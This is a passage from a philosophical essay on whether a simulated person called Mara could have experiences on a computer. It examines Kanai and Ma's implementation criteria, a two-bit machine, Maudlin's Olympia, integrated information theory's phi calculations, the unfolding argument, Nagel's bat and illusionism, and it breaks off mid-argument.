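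Bishop and Nasuto regard this kind of concession as fatal. They argue that a well-drawn map is still a map, and that even a computation tied closely to a mechanism is an abstract type that different mechanisms can share. In their view, appealing to evolution doesn't help, because natural selection favours mechanisms that work and doesn't determine a unique program for them.

If this objection worked, it would also show that a heart's pumping depends on an interpreter. Any description of a heart has to say where the heart ends and which of its movements matter, and "heart" is a type that many different organs share, but the blood circulates however we describe it. Ma and Kanai make the related point that we can describe the heart as a pump, a gland or an electrical oscillator without creating any of the activity we describe.

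Part of the disagreement is about the word "computation". Ma and Kanai accept that some readers will reserve it for symbols that someone interprets, and will regard their view as a relative of computational functionalism rather than a version of it. If Mara feels the rain because of the causal organisation of the host machine, she feels it whether or not philosophers call that organisation a computation.

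Bishop and Nasuto report that a critic called Seraphina accuses Lerchner of assuming his conclusion. They cite an analysis by Ganesh to make the same charge against functionalists. Nobody has independently observed consciousness in a machine, so anyone who counts conscious machines as evidence for functionalism has used functionalism to identify them. This is a fair warning to functionalists, but it doesn't clear Lerchner, because the two opposing arguments could both be circular.

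### From simulating a brain to realising one

The claim that the host machine "has" Mara's causal organisation could still mean several things. Kanai and Ma distinguish four relations a machine can have to a brain.

| Relation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| External simulation | Someone interprets the machine's states as standing for the brain's |
| Implementation | Some way of matching the machine's states to those of a computation gets every transition right, over the full range of inputs and disturbances |
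| Intrinsic realisation | The machine implements the computation, and the states that match are distinctions that make a difference within the machine itself |
| Duplication | The machine also has the brain's physical constitution |

One view is that external simulation is too weak for consciousness, while duplication is more than consciousness requires. On this view, the important step is from implementation to intrinsic realisation. An observer with a clever enough code might be able to match a machine's states to a mind's, but the code, rather than the machine, would determine which states went together.

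To rule this out, Kanai and Ma require the grouping of states to meet several conditions. Physical causes within the system must produce the transitions between groups, and disturbing the system must alter those transitions in lawful ways. Renaming the variables must make no difference, and a group must be defined by what it does rather than by what anyone takes it to mean. The grouping must also be closed, meaning that the present group, together with any input or disturbance, determines the next one.

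Suppose someone sorts the temperatures of Mara's forearm into "warm" (32 °C and above) and "cool" (below 32 °C), and evaporation cools the skin by 0.15 °C in one second. Skin at 32.50 °C stays warm, but skin at 32.10 °C falls to 31.95 °C and becomes cool. Knowing only that the skin is warm doesn't tell us whether it will be warm or cool a second later, so this grouping isn't closed.

These definitions give a precise meaning to "the same organisation" in Kanai and Ma's theorem about a machine and a conscious person. The machine must match the person's states, inputs, possible disturbances and internal responses one for one. It must also include whatever lies within the relevant boundary. If feeling wet depends on skin as well as on a brain, a simulated brain without simulated skin doesn't have the same organisation as the person.

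No machine will match a noisy brain exactly, so Kanai and Ma add an approximate version of the theorem. If the organisation of the machine differs from that of the brain by less than ε, then the experience differs by less than

*L* × ε

where *L* is a constant that says how sensitive experience is to changes in organisation. Nobody knows how to measure either difference, and the result simply assumes that small changes in organisation never produce large changes in experience.

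Kanai and Ma leave open whether an ordinary computer could have the organisation of a human brain. Their definitions can, however, separate cases that look alike from outside, and an example with two bits is enough to show how.

### A machine with two bits

Kanai and Ma describe a machine with two registers, *x* and *y*, each holding 0 or 1. At each step the machine receives an input *u*, also 0 or 1. The new *x* is the old *y*, and the new *y* is the old *x* XOR *u*. (XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise.) The output is always *x*.

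Start the machine with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, and give it the inputs 1, 0, 1:

| Step | *x* | *y* | Next input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | | 1 |

It outputs 0, 1, 1, 1. Suppose we run it again but force *y* to 0 just after the first step. At step 2, *x* takes the value 0 from *y*, and *y* becomes 1 XOR 0, which is 1. At step 3, *x* becomes 1, so the output is 0, 1, 0, 1.

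Three other devices can produce the original output. One is a recording of 0, 1, 1, 1. Another is a lookup table, which stores the correct output for every possible series of inputs. The last is an unfolded circuit, which has a separate *x* and *y* for each step. Signals pass through it once from beginning to end, and no part is ever used again. The four devices come apart when someone interferes with them:

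| Device | Normal run | First input changed to 0 | *y* forced to 0 once, after step 1 | *y* held at 0 from step 1 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped machine | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Unfolded circuit | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0, but only by holding several parts |
| Lookup table | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | It has no *y* | It has no *y* |
| Recording | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | It has no *y*, and still plays 0, 1, 1, 1 | As before |

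The recording fails as soon as an input changes, like the film of the toy storm.

The lookup table handles any input correctly, so nobody could expose it by talking to it, but it responds differently from the looped machine when someone changes its internal state. If the entry for the third output is changed from 1 to 0, the table's first four outputs are 0, 1, 0, 1, which happen to match the looped machine's after the interference with *y*. The looped machine's fifth output is then 1, because the change has spread, while the table's stays 0, because one entry has no effect on another. A table for Mara would contain everything she might ever say about the rain, but nothing that cooled her skin and made her say it.

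The unfolded circuit is much closer to the looped machine. It has real internal causes, and a single change to one of its parts spreads in the same way. The only difference is that no part does the job of *y* throughout. Kanai and Ma think this gives it a different internal organisation, but they leave open whether the difference matters for consciousness.

In an ordinary computer, a program can overwrite the number for Mara's skin temperature at each step, as the looped machine overwrites *y*, or it can write each new number to a fresh part of the memory and keep the old ones, which is more like the unfolded circuit. It would be strange if Mara's feelings depended on this choice, which a programmer might make just to save memory. Anyone who thinks a lasting *y* is essential needs to explain that dependence.

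### Parts that do nothing

Requiring a system to be able to respond correctly in situations that never arise excludes rocks and recordings, but it leads to a problem that the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised in 1989. His imaginary machine, Olympia, carries out one run of a program by following a fixed script. Extra machinery would take over if anything departed from the script.

In the two-bit example, suppose we attach a complete looped machine to the recording of 0, 1, 1, 1. The looped machine is switched off, but a sensor will start it in the right state if an input changes. The combination now responds correctly to every input, though as long as the inputs are 1, 0, 1, the recording plays and the looped machine does nothing. If someone jams the switch so that the looped machine can't start, nothing that happens during the run changes, but the combination would no longer respond correctly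 to other inputs. If experience depended on how the combination would respond to those other inputs, jamming an idle switch could remove it. Maudlin finds this hard to accept, and most people would agree.

Kanai and Ma reply that possibilities count only when they belong to parts that are active in the actual run. In the looped machine, *y* is one of these parts because the machine reads it and writes to it at every step. The same register would carry the effects of any interference. The backup attached to the recording is idle, so neither attaching it nor jamming it changes the recording's organisation. On this view, a recording of Mara with an idle copy of her program attached would have no experiences, whether or not anyone had jammed the switch.

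This deals with Olympia, but working machines have idle parts too. In the normal run, the XOR rule receives the pairs 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 1 and 1, but never 0 and 0. Suppose the looped machine has a separate component for that case, and without it the result would be 1 instead of 0. Removing the component would leave the whole run unchanged. But if the first input had been 0, the altered machine would have produced 0, 1, 1, 1 instead of 0, 1, 0, 1.

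If the component doesn't count because it is idle, the machine wasn't really following the XOR rule during the run. If it does count, an idle part can matter after all. Kanai and Ma could say that the relevant part is the whole XOR gate, which is active at every step, and not a component within it. But that depends on how finely we divide the machine, and they admit that they have no rule for choosing the right grain. (Integrated information theory does have one, which they don't accept.)

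Brains raise the same difficulty. A woman standing in the rain has neurons that would have fired if the sun had come out. Suppose a surgeon had silenced those neurons for a minute while it rained, when they would not have fired anyway. Her brain activity would have been the same, and few people would expect her to have felt less cold.

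## Whether the wiring of the computer rules out an inside

According to integrated information theory (IIT), silencing those idle neurons could have changed what the woman felt. A neuron that is quiet but could have fired still limits what her brain can do next, while a silenced neuron has no influence. IIT starts from the inside view, as Mara's defenders do, but it implies that Mara has none if she runs on an ordinary computer.

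The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of information, which requires physical and not merely functional integration.

### From experience to wiring

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts with properties that every experience supposedly has, then sets out what a physical system would need to match them. Most other theories of consciousness start with brains or behaviour and try to work towards experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) present a recent version of IIT in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. The table applies it to a woman who feels cold rain while she watches a gull.

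| Every experience | In the rain | What the physical system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exists for its subject | The cold is hers, whether or not anyone is watching | Its parts affect one another, and not only things outside |
| Is specific | She feels this cold, under this grey sky | Its present state picks out a particular past state and future state |
| Is unified | She has one experience of cold and gull, not two separate ones | No way of cutting it in two leaves its workings unchanged |
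| Is definite | It includes the gull but not her blood pressure | It has one set of parts, at one scale |
| Has a structure | The cold is on her neck and the gull is above her | Its parts have effects singly and in combination |

In IIT, "physical" means only the power to affect other things and be affected by them. An experimenter can discover this power by changing one part of a system and seeing whether the others change.

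The step from the first column to the last is open to doubt. Seeing flight doesn't require a flying brain, so it isn't obvious that a unified experience requires a unified physical system. Tononi's side can answer that flight is part of what the woman sees, whereas unity is a feature of her experience itself. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that the physical system must have the kind of unity IIT measures.

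### Two counters

The measure, called phi (φ), is roughly how much less a system's present state reveals about its past and future states when the system is cut at its weakest point. To calculate it, one replaces the signals that cross a cut with random ones and works out how much of this information is lost. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) describes the final step, which is to find the cut that causes the smallest loss and take that loss as φ.

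In a simple example, two counters each have two cells that hold 0 or 1, and each counter lights a lamp on every fourth tick.

- **Looped counter.** The new *a* is the old *b*, and the new *b* is the opposite of the old *a*.
- **Straight counter.** *l* flips at every tick, and *h* flips whenever *l* was 1.

| Tick | Looped counter (*a*, *b*) | Straight counter (*h*, *l*) | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
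| Start | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Off |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Off |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | Off |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | On |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Off |

In the looped counter, each cell depends on the other. If random noise replaces the signal from *a* to *b*, the next value of *b* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and one bit of information is lost. Replacing the signal from *b* to *a* with noise also loses one bit, so φ is 1 bit on this simplified calculation.

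In the straight counter, *h* depends on *l*, but *l* doesn't depend on *h*. Cutting the path from *h* to *l* changes nothing, because no signal travels along it, so φ is 0. The straight counter is two small systems, one of which drives the other. According to IIT, the looped counter would have a tiny amount of experience and the straight counter as a whole would have none, although their lamps behave identically.

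A brain contains an enormous number of overlapping sets of neurons that might have some φ. IIT therefore adds a rule called *exclusion*, under which only the set with the greatest φ has an experience. The rule also applies to scale, so neurons might count but not the molecules inside them. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) suggests that in a person the set with the greatest φ, called the *complex*, is probably in the central and rear parts of the cortex.

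### Four gates and a computer

Tononi and Koch (2015) concluded that a digital computer would experience next to nothing, even while faithfully simulating a human brain. An earlier version of the paper, *Consciousness* (2014), gives their reason. They suspected that the computer would divide into many small complexes, because each element in a digital circuit connects to only a few others. They added that any value of φ calculated for the simulated brain would also be only simulated.

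Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, replaced the suspicion with a calculation. Their main example is a system of four logic gates, called P, Q, R and S. They designed a basic computer that simulates the four gates. It keeps its program in memory, as the machine that runs Mara would, and it reproduces the behaviour of the original exactly. *Only what exists can cause* summarises the results:

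| | The four gates | The computer that simulates them |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gates | 4 | 117 |
| φ of the whole | Above 0 | 0 |
| What hangs together | All four gates | Only small pieces, such as memory registers and the clock |

There are about 8 × 10³⁴ ways to divide 117 gates into two groups, but a single harmless cut is enough to make φ zero. A clock that sends pulses to the rest of the machine and receives nothing back allows such a cut, like *l* in the straight counter. No set that includes both the clock and the parts it drives can have any φ. The same is true of a memory cell that holds part of a program and never changes while the program runs. Such pieces can still have a little φ by themselves, because each affects its own next state.

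Loading another program changes the values in the memory but not the gates or the wires between them. Findlay and colleagues found that their conclusion didn't depend on what the simulated system did, and *Only what exists can cause* adds that the small pieces would have the same causal structure whatever the computer was simulating. If the host machine switched from simulating Mara to simulating the toy storm, then according to IIT it would have the same fragments of experience as before, and none of them would be about rain.

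Findlay and colleagues also state that the size of the computer makes no difference. This seems plausible for machines of the same basic design, but a data centre has many processors and far more feedback than a 117-gate computer. They are a little cautious, writing that a computer could "possibly" simulate the neurons in our brains without having our experience. Their calculation proves that φ can differ between two systems that do the same thing, but this is evidence about experience only if φ measures experience.

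### Black holes and galaxies

The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who worked on both papers with Tononi, also compares a simulated brain with a simulated black hole. He argues that a computer simulating a brain gains none of the causal power that a brain has over itself, just as a computer simulating a black hole gains no mass.

Other people who use this comparison often can't say what corresponds to mass, but Koch can point to φ. Unlike mass, φ depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on how much matter they contain. A machine made of silicon, or even of Searle's water pipes, could have as much φ as a brain if its parts had the right physical connections. IIT therefore gives engineers the test for causal powers that Searle never supplied, and it doesn't require living cells. In the five-level scheme of *From cacophony to hierarchy*, IIT belongs at the level of a system's own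 physical causal structure.

Beisbart (2014), in *Are We Sims?*, reaches a similar conclusion without any theory of consciousness. He grants for the sake of argument that anything with a suitable structure has experiences, whatever it is made of. He then asks whether an all-purpose computer acquires such a structure by simulating a brain.

The computer resembles the brain in that its successive states correspond to successive states of the brain. Suppose that after each step the computer prints a line of numbers describing the whole simulated brain. We can pair each state of the computer with the line it prints next, and each line with the brain states that fit it. This correspondence is why scientists can learn about the brain from the computer. But it holds only between whole states, and doesn't match parts of the computer with parts of the brain.

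Beisbart's example is a simulation of particles that attract one another. In the model, a particle's movement depends on the positions of all the others, but the computer gets the number for its position from a few registers, perhaps by addition. The number also depends, less directly, on the hardware that stores the program, and nothing among the particles corresponds to a program. The number may even move around in memory. The same would be true of the numbers for Mara's neurons.

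He then presents believers in conscious simulations with a dilemma. The computer states that correspond to conscious brain states have no simple physical property in common, so grouping them together is like using Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. Nobody bases predictions on whether things are grue. If experience depends on this odd collection of states, a highly artificial property has real consequences. If it depends only on natural physical properties, a computer simulating a brain is much like one simulating a galaxy, and it would be unreasonable to think that only the first is conscious.

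This argument is strong against anyone who infers experience from a simulation's accuracy alone. It is weaker against a functionalist, because the two programs also respond differently when someone changes a number. Lowering a number in one program makes Mara's cold receptors fire faster, while lowering a number in the other shifts a star. These differences are facts about the physical machine, even if they take a long time to describe. The brain states in which different people feel cold may not share a simple chemical property either.

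Beisbart considers a version of this reply. He says a brain and an ordinary computer don't implement the same many-part automaton, at least if we divide both into natural components. Whether he is right depends on what makes a component natural, and the same question arises when IIT takes logic gates as its units.

### Which parts count

Kanai and Ma agree with IIT that the structure responsible for experience must belong to the system itself. They object that calculations like the one for the 117 gates begin by classifying the machine as a digital computer and treating its hardware elements as the units. In their view, this imposes the units from outside, since a unit could also combine several elements.

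The straight counter shows how much φ can depend on the choice of variables. We can keep *h* but replace *l* with a new variable *m*, which is 1 when *h* and *l* differ and 0 when they are the same. At successive ticks, the pair (*h*, *m*) is then (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), the same sequence as in the looped counter. The new *h* is the old *m*, and the new *m* is the opposite of the old *h*. The same calculation now gives a φ of 1 bit instead of 0, although the device has not changed.

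Under IIT, *m* doesn't qualify as a unit. Albantakis and colleagues require each unit to be irreducible in its own right, and *m* combines *h* and *l*, which don't form an irreducible pair. The same rule would stop an engineer from treating the scattered circuits that track one of Mara's neurons as a single unit.

But the engineer can measure *m*, and can change it without changing *h* by flipping *l*, so *m* is more than a label. The rule therefore excludes more than arbitrary interpretations, and it needs its own justification. Kanai and Ma don't claim to know which description is the system's own, only that it isn't automatically the hardware description.

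Under IIT, the right scale isn't always that of the smallest parts either. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) examines two units that carry out the AND operation imperfectly. An earlier analysis had found that the pair has more causal power as one large unit than as two small ones. With an updated measure, which has more depends on how reliable the units are. The right scale for a machine might therefore depend on the noise in its chips and on the version of the measure used.

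Kanai and Ma's other disagreement is about exclusion. They allow that a system might support experience at more than one scale at once, so something at the scale of the transistors wouldn't prevent Mara from having an experience at the scale of her simulated neurons. They don't claim that exclusion is false. There is a good reason for some such rule. Without one, a woman's brain and the same brain minus a single neuron might both have experiences, so one body might contain many almost identical subjects.

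Exclusion probably matters less for Mara than the choice of units. If her simulated neurons can't be units, dropping exclusion doesn't help her, since the computer as a whole still has no φ. If they can be units, her simulated brain might have far more φ than any register or clock, and exclusion would then favour her brain over those parts.

### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog argued that experiments can't support IIT, or any other theory that ties consciousness to causal structure in this way. Their *unfolding argument* goes roughly like this:

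1. Researchers find out what people experience from what they say and do.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a network without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, over any limited period.
3. According to IIT, the first network may be conscious, but the second has no φ and can't be.
4. The two networks say and do the same things, so no experiment of the usual kind could show that only one of them is conscious.
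5. So the theory is either false or untestable.

It is false if we accept what the second network says about its experience, and untestable if we don't.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes two circuits that operate an electronic tollbooth, one with feedback and one without. Both store three bits, and their internal states match one for one, but only the circuit with feedback has φ above 0. Since both need the same amount of memory, a shortage of memory can't explain why a conscious system would evolve. This undermines the argument that evolution would always have chosen feedback because unfolding a brain into a system without it would take an impractical number of parts.

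Kanai and Ma answer that a researcher can tell the two networks apart by interfering with their parts, as with the two-bit machine. But Doerig and colleagues never denied that the structures differ, and the interference doesn't show which network feels anything.

The philosopher Niccolò Negro gives a better answer, that IIT's first evidence is our own experience rather than behaviour. Each of us knows from our own case that there is experience and what it is generally like. Researchers can then test the theory on healthy people, whose reports everyone trusts, and extend it to machines if it succeeds. Scientists reason this way about the insides of stars, which nobody can visit. But success in human brains would leave open whether φ is responsible for experience or whether something else that accompanies φ in brains is.

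Nor have the tests on brains settled the matter. In 2023 Christof Koch had to hand over some wine to Chalmers after losing a bet that neuroscientists would by then have found how the brain produces consciousness. Koch writes in Scientific American that IIT and its main rival, global workspace theory, reach opposite conclusions about machines. (On the rival theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once.)

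Functionalist theories may be impossible to falsify, even if the unfolding argument seems to help them. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) considers theories based only on the function a system computes, which treat a machine and a universal computer simulating it as equivalent. Swapping one for the other can't count against such a theory, because it predicts the same experience for both. But if researchers infer experience from outputs, and the theory predicts experience from the same outputs, no result could falsify it.

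In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) requires a theory of consciousness to be non-trivial as well as falsifiable. Hoel argues that there are systems with the same inputs and outputs as a language model, that no non-trivial theory could call them conscious, and that language models are too similar to them to be conscious either. Hoel also argues that consciousness requires continual learning. Mara's simulated brain would go on learning, so the conclusion about language models doesn't apply directly to her.

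IIT has also drawn criticism for finding consciousness where hardly anyone expects it. Aaronson pointed out that, under IIT, a large enough circuit for decoding Reed–Solomon codes, which correct errors in data, would have far more consciousness than a human being, even though the circuit is simple. Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me* introduces Tononi's 14-page reply, which defends the idea that a grid of gates could be conscious. Anyone who distrusts the intuition that Searle's water pipes couldn't understand Chinese should be equally wary of the intuition that a grid couldn't be conscious. Still, a theory that implies the grid has a rich experience and Mara has none needs strong evidence, and IIT doesn't have enough so far.

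### One Mara on two machines

If IIT is right, the same simulated Mara could have an inside view on one kind of hardware and none on another. Cerullo (2015), who criticizes the theory in *The Problem with Phi*, reports that Tononi and Koch draw this distinction themselves. In their view, a *neuromorphic* machine, with electronic parts connected much as neurons are, could be conscious, but an ordinary computer running an equivalent simulation could not. Beisbart makes a similar exception for special hardware, which he thinks might resemble a brain closely enough to have experiences.

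Only Mara's brain would need to run on neuromorphic hardware. Engineers could simulate the rain, her coat and the gull on an ordinary computer and send signals from it to the neuromorphic machine.

Now suppose the engineers move her brain to the ordinary computer during a rain shower. The rain keeps cooling her skin, her simulated neurons fire in the same pattern, and she keeps saying that she is freezing. According to IIT, she stops feeling cold when the transfer happens but, like the man in Chalmers's dancing argument, she cannot remark on the change.

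In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) criticises this side of IIT using variations on the thought experiment in which a patient's neurons are gradually replaced by chips. Tononi and Chalmers can agree that the patient still feels cold as long as each chip keeps its neuron's physical connections. They disagree if the surgeons then merge the chips into one stored-program computer, because at some point φ would collapse.

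Shanahan sees a tension here with what IIT implies about self-knowledge, but he neither rejects the theory outright nor champions functionalism. A clear-thinking patient would be wrong about her own experience, as in Chalmers's fading argument. IIT's supporters can accept this, since they already separate what a system does from what it feels. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) draw a related distinction in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, arguing that intelligence alone isn't enough for subjective experience. An engineer who agreed with them about Mara would have to study the circuit diagram as well as the program, and give little weight to what she said about the rain.

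## How much an outside description can say about the inside

An engineer who gives little weight to what Mara says about the rain can still examine the machine, read the program and decode the stored numbers. Each gives an outside description of the same storm, but some reveal far more than others about what Mara feels, if she feels anything.

Take the second in which evaporating water cooled a patch of her forearm.

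| What the engineer describes | What the engineer can report | What this reveals about the feeling, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware | The machine is warm, dry and at rest, and it turned 600 joules of electricity into heat | Almost nothing, since the report could be the same on a sunny day |
| The program text | There are rules for evaporation, cold receptors and neurons | What would make Mara feel cold, but not whether it is raining |
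| The decoded simulated world | Her skin cooled from 32.00 to 31.85 °C, her cold receptors sped up from 8 to 14 firings a second, and she said she was soaked | Where the cold would seem to be, roughly how strong it would be, and whether it was growing |

"Warm, dry and at rest" leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes one state of the machine from another. A complete list of voltages would include all of it, but would be useless without the programmers' key. In *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), a novel about simulated people called Copies, one Copy runs inside a silent, motionless cubic metre of crystal in a basement vault. He takes a long, hot shower and searches the droplets on his skin for flaws. Later he reflects that someone who had the raw numbers but not the coding conventions could study them for a lifetime without learning which one was his blood sugar.

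With the key, the engineer can decode the numbers and tell whether Mara was attending to the gull or to her wet collar, and whether this shower chilled her more than yesterday's. But the engineer knows what such signals feel like only because researchers put cold probes on people's skin and asked what they felt. Applying this to Mara assumes that her experience, if she has any, depends on her simulated brain the way ours depends on a biological one.

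### What the bat was for

Nagel chose bats as his example because hardly anyone doubts that they have experience, although their main sense is unlike any of ours. Most bats perceive their surroundings by sonar. They shriek at a high pitch, and their brains work out the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things from the echoes. Nagel could imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but this told him only what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat.

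The argument in *What is it like to be a bat?* goes roughly like this:

1. To form an idea of what an experience is like, one has to take up the point of view of the creature that has it, at least partly.
2. Physical science makes its descriptions more objective by relying less on any particular point of view. A Martian who couldn't see could still understand lightning.
3. So making a description of a bat more objective takes us further from what sonar is like for the bat.

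Step 3 doesn't apply to lightning, because physicists can set aside how the flash looks to us and still be studying lightning. If we set aside the bat's point of view, it's hard to say what is left of its experience.

Nagel thought we could tell from a bat's structure and behaviour that sonar is a kind of three-dimensional forward perception, and that bats feel some versions of pain, fear and hunger. But he thought we can't conceive the specific character of these experiences. He concluded that we don't yet understand how experience could be physical, not that it isn't. In the preface to the 2024 edition of *What is it like to be a bat?*, he says he wants science to expand to include consciousness, correcting readers who think he placed it beyond the reach of science.

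The argument limits what we can know about Mara less than one might expect. Nagel says that a point of view is a type, which similar individuals can share, so one person can often know what another's experience is like. Mara has a copy of a human brain, so an engineer who has been caught in the rain can imagine her situation as easily as a colleague's. The simulated gull's situation is harder to imagine, like a bat's. But we don't know whether Mara has any experience at all, while we are confident that bats do, even though we can't imagine theirs.

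Nagel's argument can't settle that doubt, because it starts from a creature whose experience nobody questions. But one of his footnotes helps explain why the doubt persists. If someone looked into his brain while he was looking at the *Mona Lisa* and found a tiny image of the painting there, they would have no reason to identify that image with his experience. Likewise, if an engineer decoded a sharp picture of a gull from Mara's visual cortex, it would show what she would be experiencing if she were experiencing anything, but not that she was.

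Nagel hoped researchers could narrow the gap with an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to beings who can't have them. One could start by trying to explain sight to someone blind from birth. He expected this to work best for the structure of experience, and the decoded storm has plenty of it. Even an engineer who had never felt cold could learn that Mara's cold spreads down her neck and is sharpest when a new drop lands. But Nagel thought any such account would leave something out.

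### The reply that nothing is left out

Illusionists deny that an outside description leaves anything out. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, uses "illusionism" for the view that experiences don't really have *phenomenal properties*, the felt qualities that supposedly make them like something to have. On this view, when we attend to our sensations, we are aware of complicated physical states but misrepresent them as having simple, indescribable qualities, much as a conjuring trick works because the audience doesn't see everything the conjuror does.

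If this is right, an engineer who had described Mara's sensory states, all their effects and how she monitors them would have nothing further to discover. The engineer could also explain why Mara insists there *is* something further. Frankish still thinks people have an inner life. He says that an experience is like something for a creature, in one good sense, if the creature represents the experience to itself.

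Frankish's case uses *zombies*, imaginary beings whose brains and behaviour match ours but who have no felt qualities. Zombies would talk about their feelings as we do and with as much conviction. So if felt qualities are something beyond the physical, we can explain everything people say about them without supposing that they exist. Frankish compares this to explaining reports of UFOs without any UFOs, which would be a good reason to stop believing in them. A physicalist can escape this argument by saying that felt qualities are physical and do cause what we say. Frankish answers that whatever resists physical explanation and appears from only one perspective is probably an illusion, and that we cannot check introspection from the inside.

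One objection is that an illusion of feeling cold is already a feeling. Frankish anticipates this by insisting that the introspective states behind the illusion have no felt qualities either. *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Schwitzgebel's commentary on Frankish's paper, offers a more modest defence of experience. It defines experience by examples, which include sensations, vivid emotions and dreams but not the release of growth hormone. This definition doesn't imply that experiences are private, inexplicable or impossible to be wrong about, so someone can doubt all of that and still accept that people feel rain. It seems the better starting point, since nobody has explained in detail how the supposed illusion works.

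Illusionism wouldn't settle Mara's case by itself. Searle could reply that nothing in a computer represents anything, so Mara wouldn't even be under an illusion. But if the host machine really has her causal organisation, an illusionist has little reason to think she lacks anything we have.

### Slower, later and on paper

Engineers can drastically change how the hardware runs without changing the decoded world. If they run Mara a thousand times more slowly, one second of her rain takes 16 minutes and 40 seconds, but her whole street slows down with her, so she could detect the change only through a signal from outside. Egan's Copy gets such a signal when he watches live television from the outside world. He runs seventeen times slower than a living brain, so an episode goes by in under two minutes for him.

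Now suppose they stop the program for a year with a raindrop just above Mara's sleeve. They save the numbers, and when they restart the machine, it calculates the next step from them and the drop lands on her sleeve. Mara has lost nothing during the pause, unlike a patient who wakes after a year in a coma and has lost muscle and missed a birthday.

The engineers could even replace the computer with a clerk who works on paper, as slowly as the last worker in Chalmers's argument. With a thousand steps to a simulated second, one second of rain would then take 3.2 million years. The person who proposed the pencil-and-paper case online meant it as a refutation of conscious simulations:

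1. If a computer's calculation of a person's brain is enough for experience, the same calculation on paper is enough too.
2. Marks on paper could never produce an experience.
3. So the computer's calculation isn't enough either.

The argument is valid, so anyone who believes that simulations can be conscious has to reject one of the first two premises. One reader rejected the first, on the grounds that a voltage on a wire reliably drives the next logic gate, whereas a pencil mark doesn't force anyone to do the next sum. But this is only a difference in reliability. A clerk who always obeyed the rules would make each mark depend on earlier marks, and a clerk who took a break would only pause Mara.

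The second premise relies on the thought that graphite can't feel, which describes the hardware. "There is only a clerk with some paper" leaves out as much about Mara as "the machine is dry" does. The proposer of the case later suspected that the argument was one "from incredulity", having worked out what functionalism implied and found it too strange to be true. That seems fair, but the strangeness is still some reason for doubt, because nobody has independent evidence that experience can depend on a calculation like this.

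### Counting to ten

In *Permutation City*, Paul Durham experiments on a Copy made from a scan of himself. The Copy repeatedly counts aloud from one to ten. Normally the computer produces a full description of the Copy's brain for every millisecond of the Copy's time, but Durham keeps lengthening the gaps until consecutive descriptions are ten seconds apart. A second Copy runs normally in identical surroundings as a control, and neither Copy knows which he is.

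The Copy feels a little giddy, mostly from knowing what Durham is doing, but he hears himself say every number. During the longest gap he prods a cut on his arm, and it stings. He knows he will *remember* the sting because the next full description of his brain will include the memory, but this doesn't satisfy him, since "Pain was more than the memory of pain". He supposes that the intermediate calculations must somehow fill the gap. Egan has Durham confirm that the two Copies stayed identical apart from small discrepancies that soon died away. Durham then deletes one of them to save money and won't say which.

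In later trials, according to SuperSummary's plot summary, the Copy still notices nothing, even when Durham scrambles the order of its brain states and then scatters the calculation across thousands of groups of processors around the world and through time.

The two-bit machine of Kanai and Ma can show what scrambling involves. Its new *x* is the old *y*, and its new *y* is the old *x* XOR the input. Applying these rules twice gives a shortcut:

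*x* after two steps = *x* now XOR the first input

*y* after two steps = *y* now XOR the second input

If the machine starts with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 and receives the inputs 1 and 0, both registers hold 1 at step 2. Anyone can then work backwards to step 1, where *y* equals the *x* of step 2, which is 1, and *x* equals the *y* of step 2 XOR the second input, or 1 XOR 0, which is 1. Working backwards gives the same states as the ordinary run, but produces step 2 before step 1.

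Such a shortcut probably doesn't exist for a brain. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions, Egan admits that finding the Copy's state ten seconds ahead would almost certainly require calculating thousands of states in between. He kept the scene because it was the simplest way to dramatise the idea. A feasible version would first calculate the intermediate states in some obscure code, then write them out in the usual format in any order.

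Slowing or pausing a simulation preserves its causal organisation, but scrambling the order of its steps alters it, although the novel's Copy couldn't detect the difference. In the ordinary run of the two-bit machine, forcing *y* to 0 at step 1 changes *x* at step 2. In the scrambled run it can't, because step 2 is already finished. A functionalist can therefore say that Mara would feel the rain on a slow machine or after a pause, and still doubt that she would feel it if someone calculated her moments out of order.

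### Why it proves little that she could not tell

It is tempting to argue that if Mara couldn't tell the difference, there was no difference in how things were for her. But, like the man in Chalmers's dancing argument, she would say "nothing has changed" either way, because the program and her earlier state lead to those words. One can put this in terms of odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of her saying it if she feels the same ÷ chance of her saying it if she doesn't)

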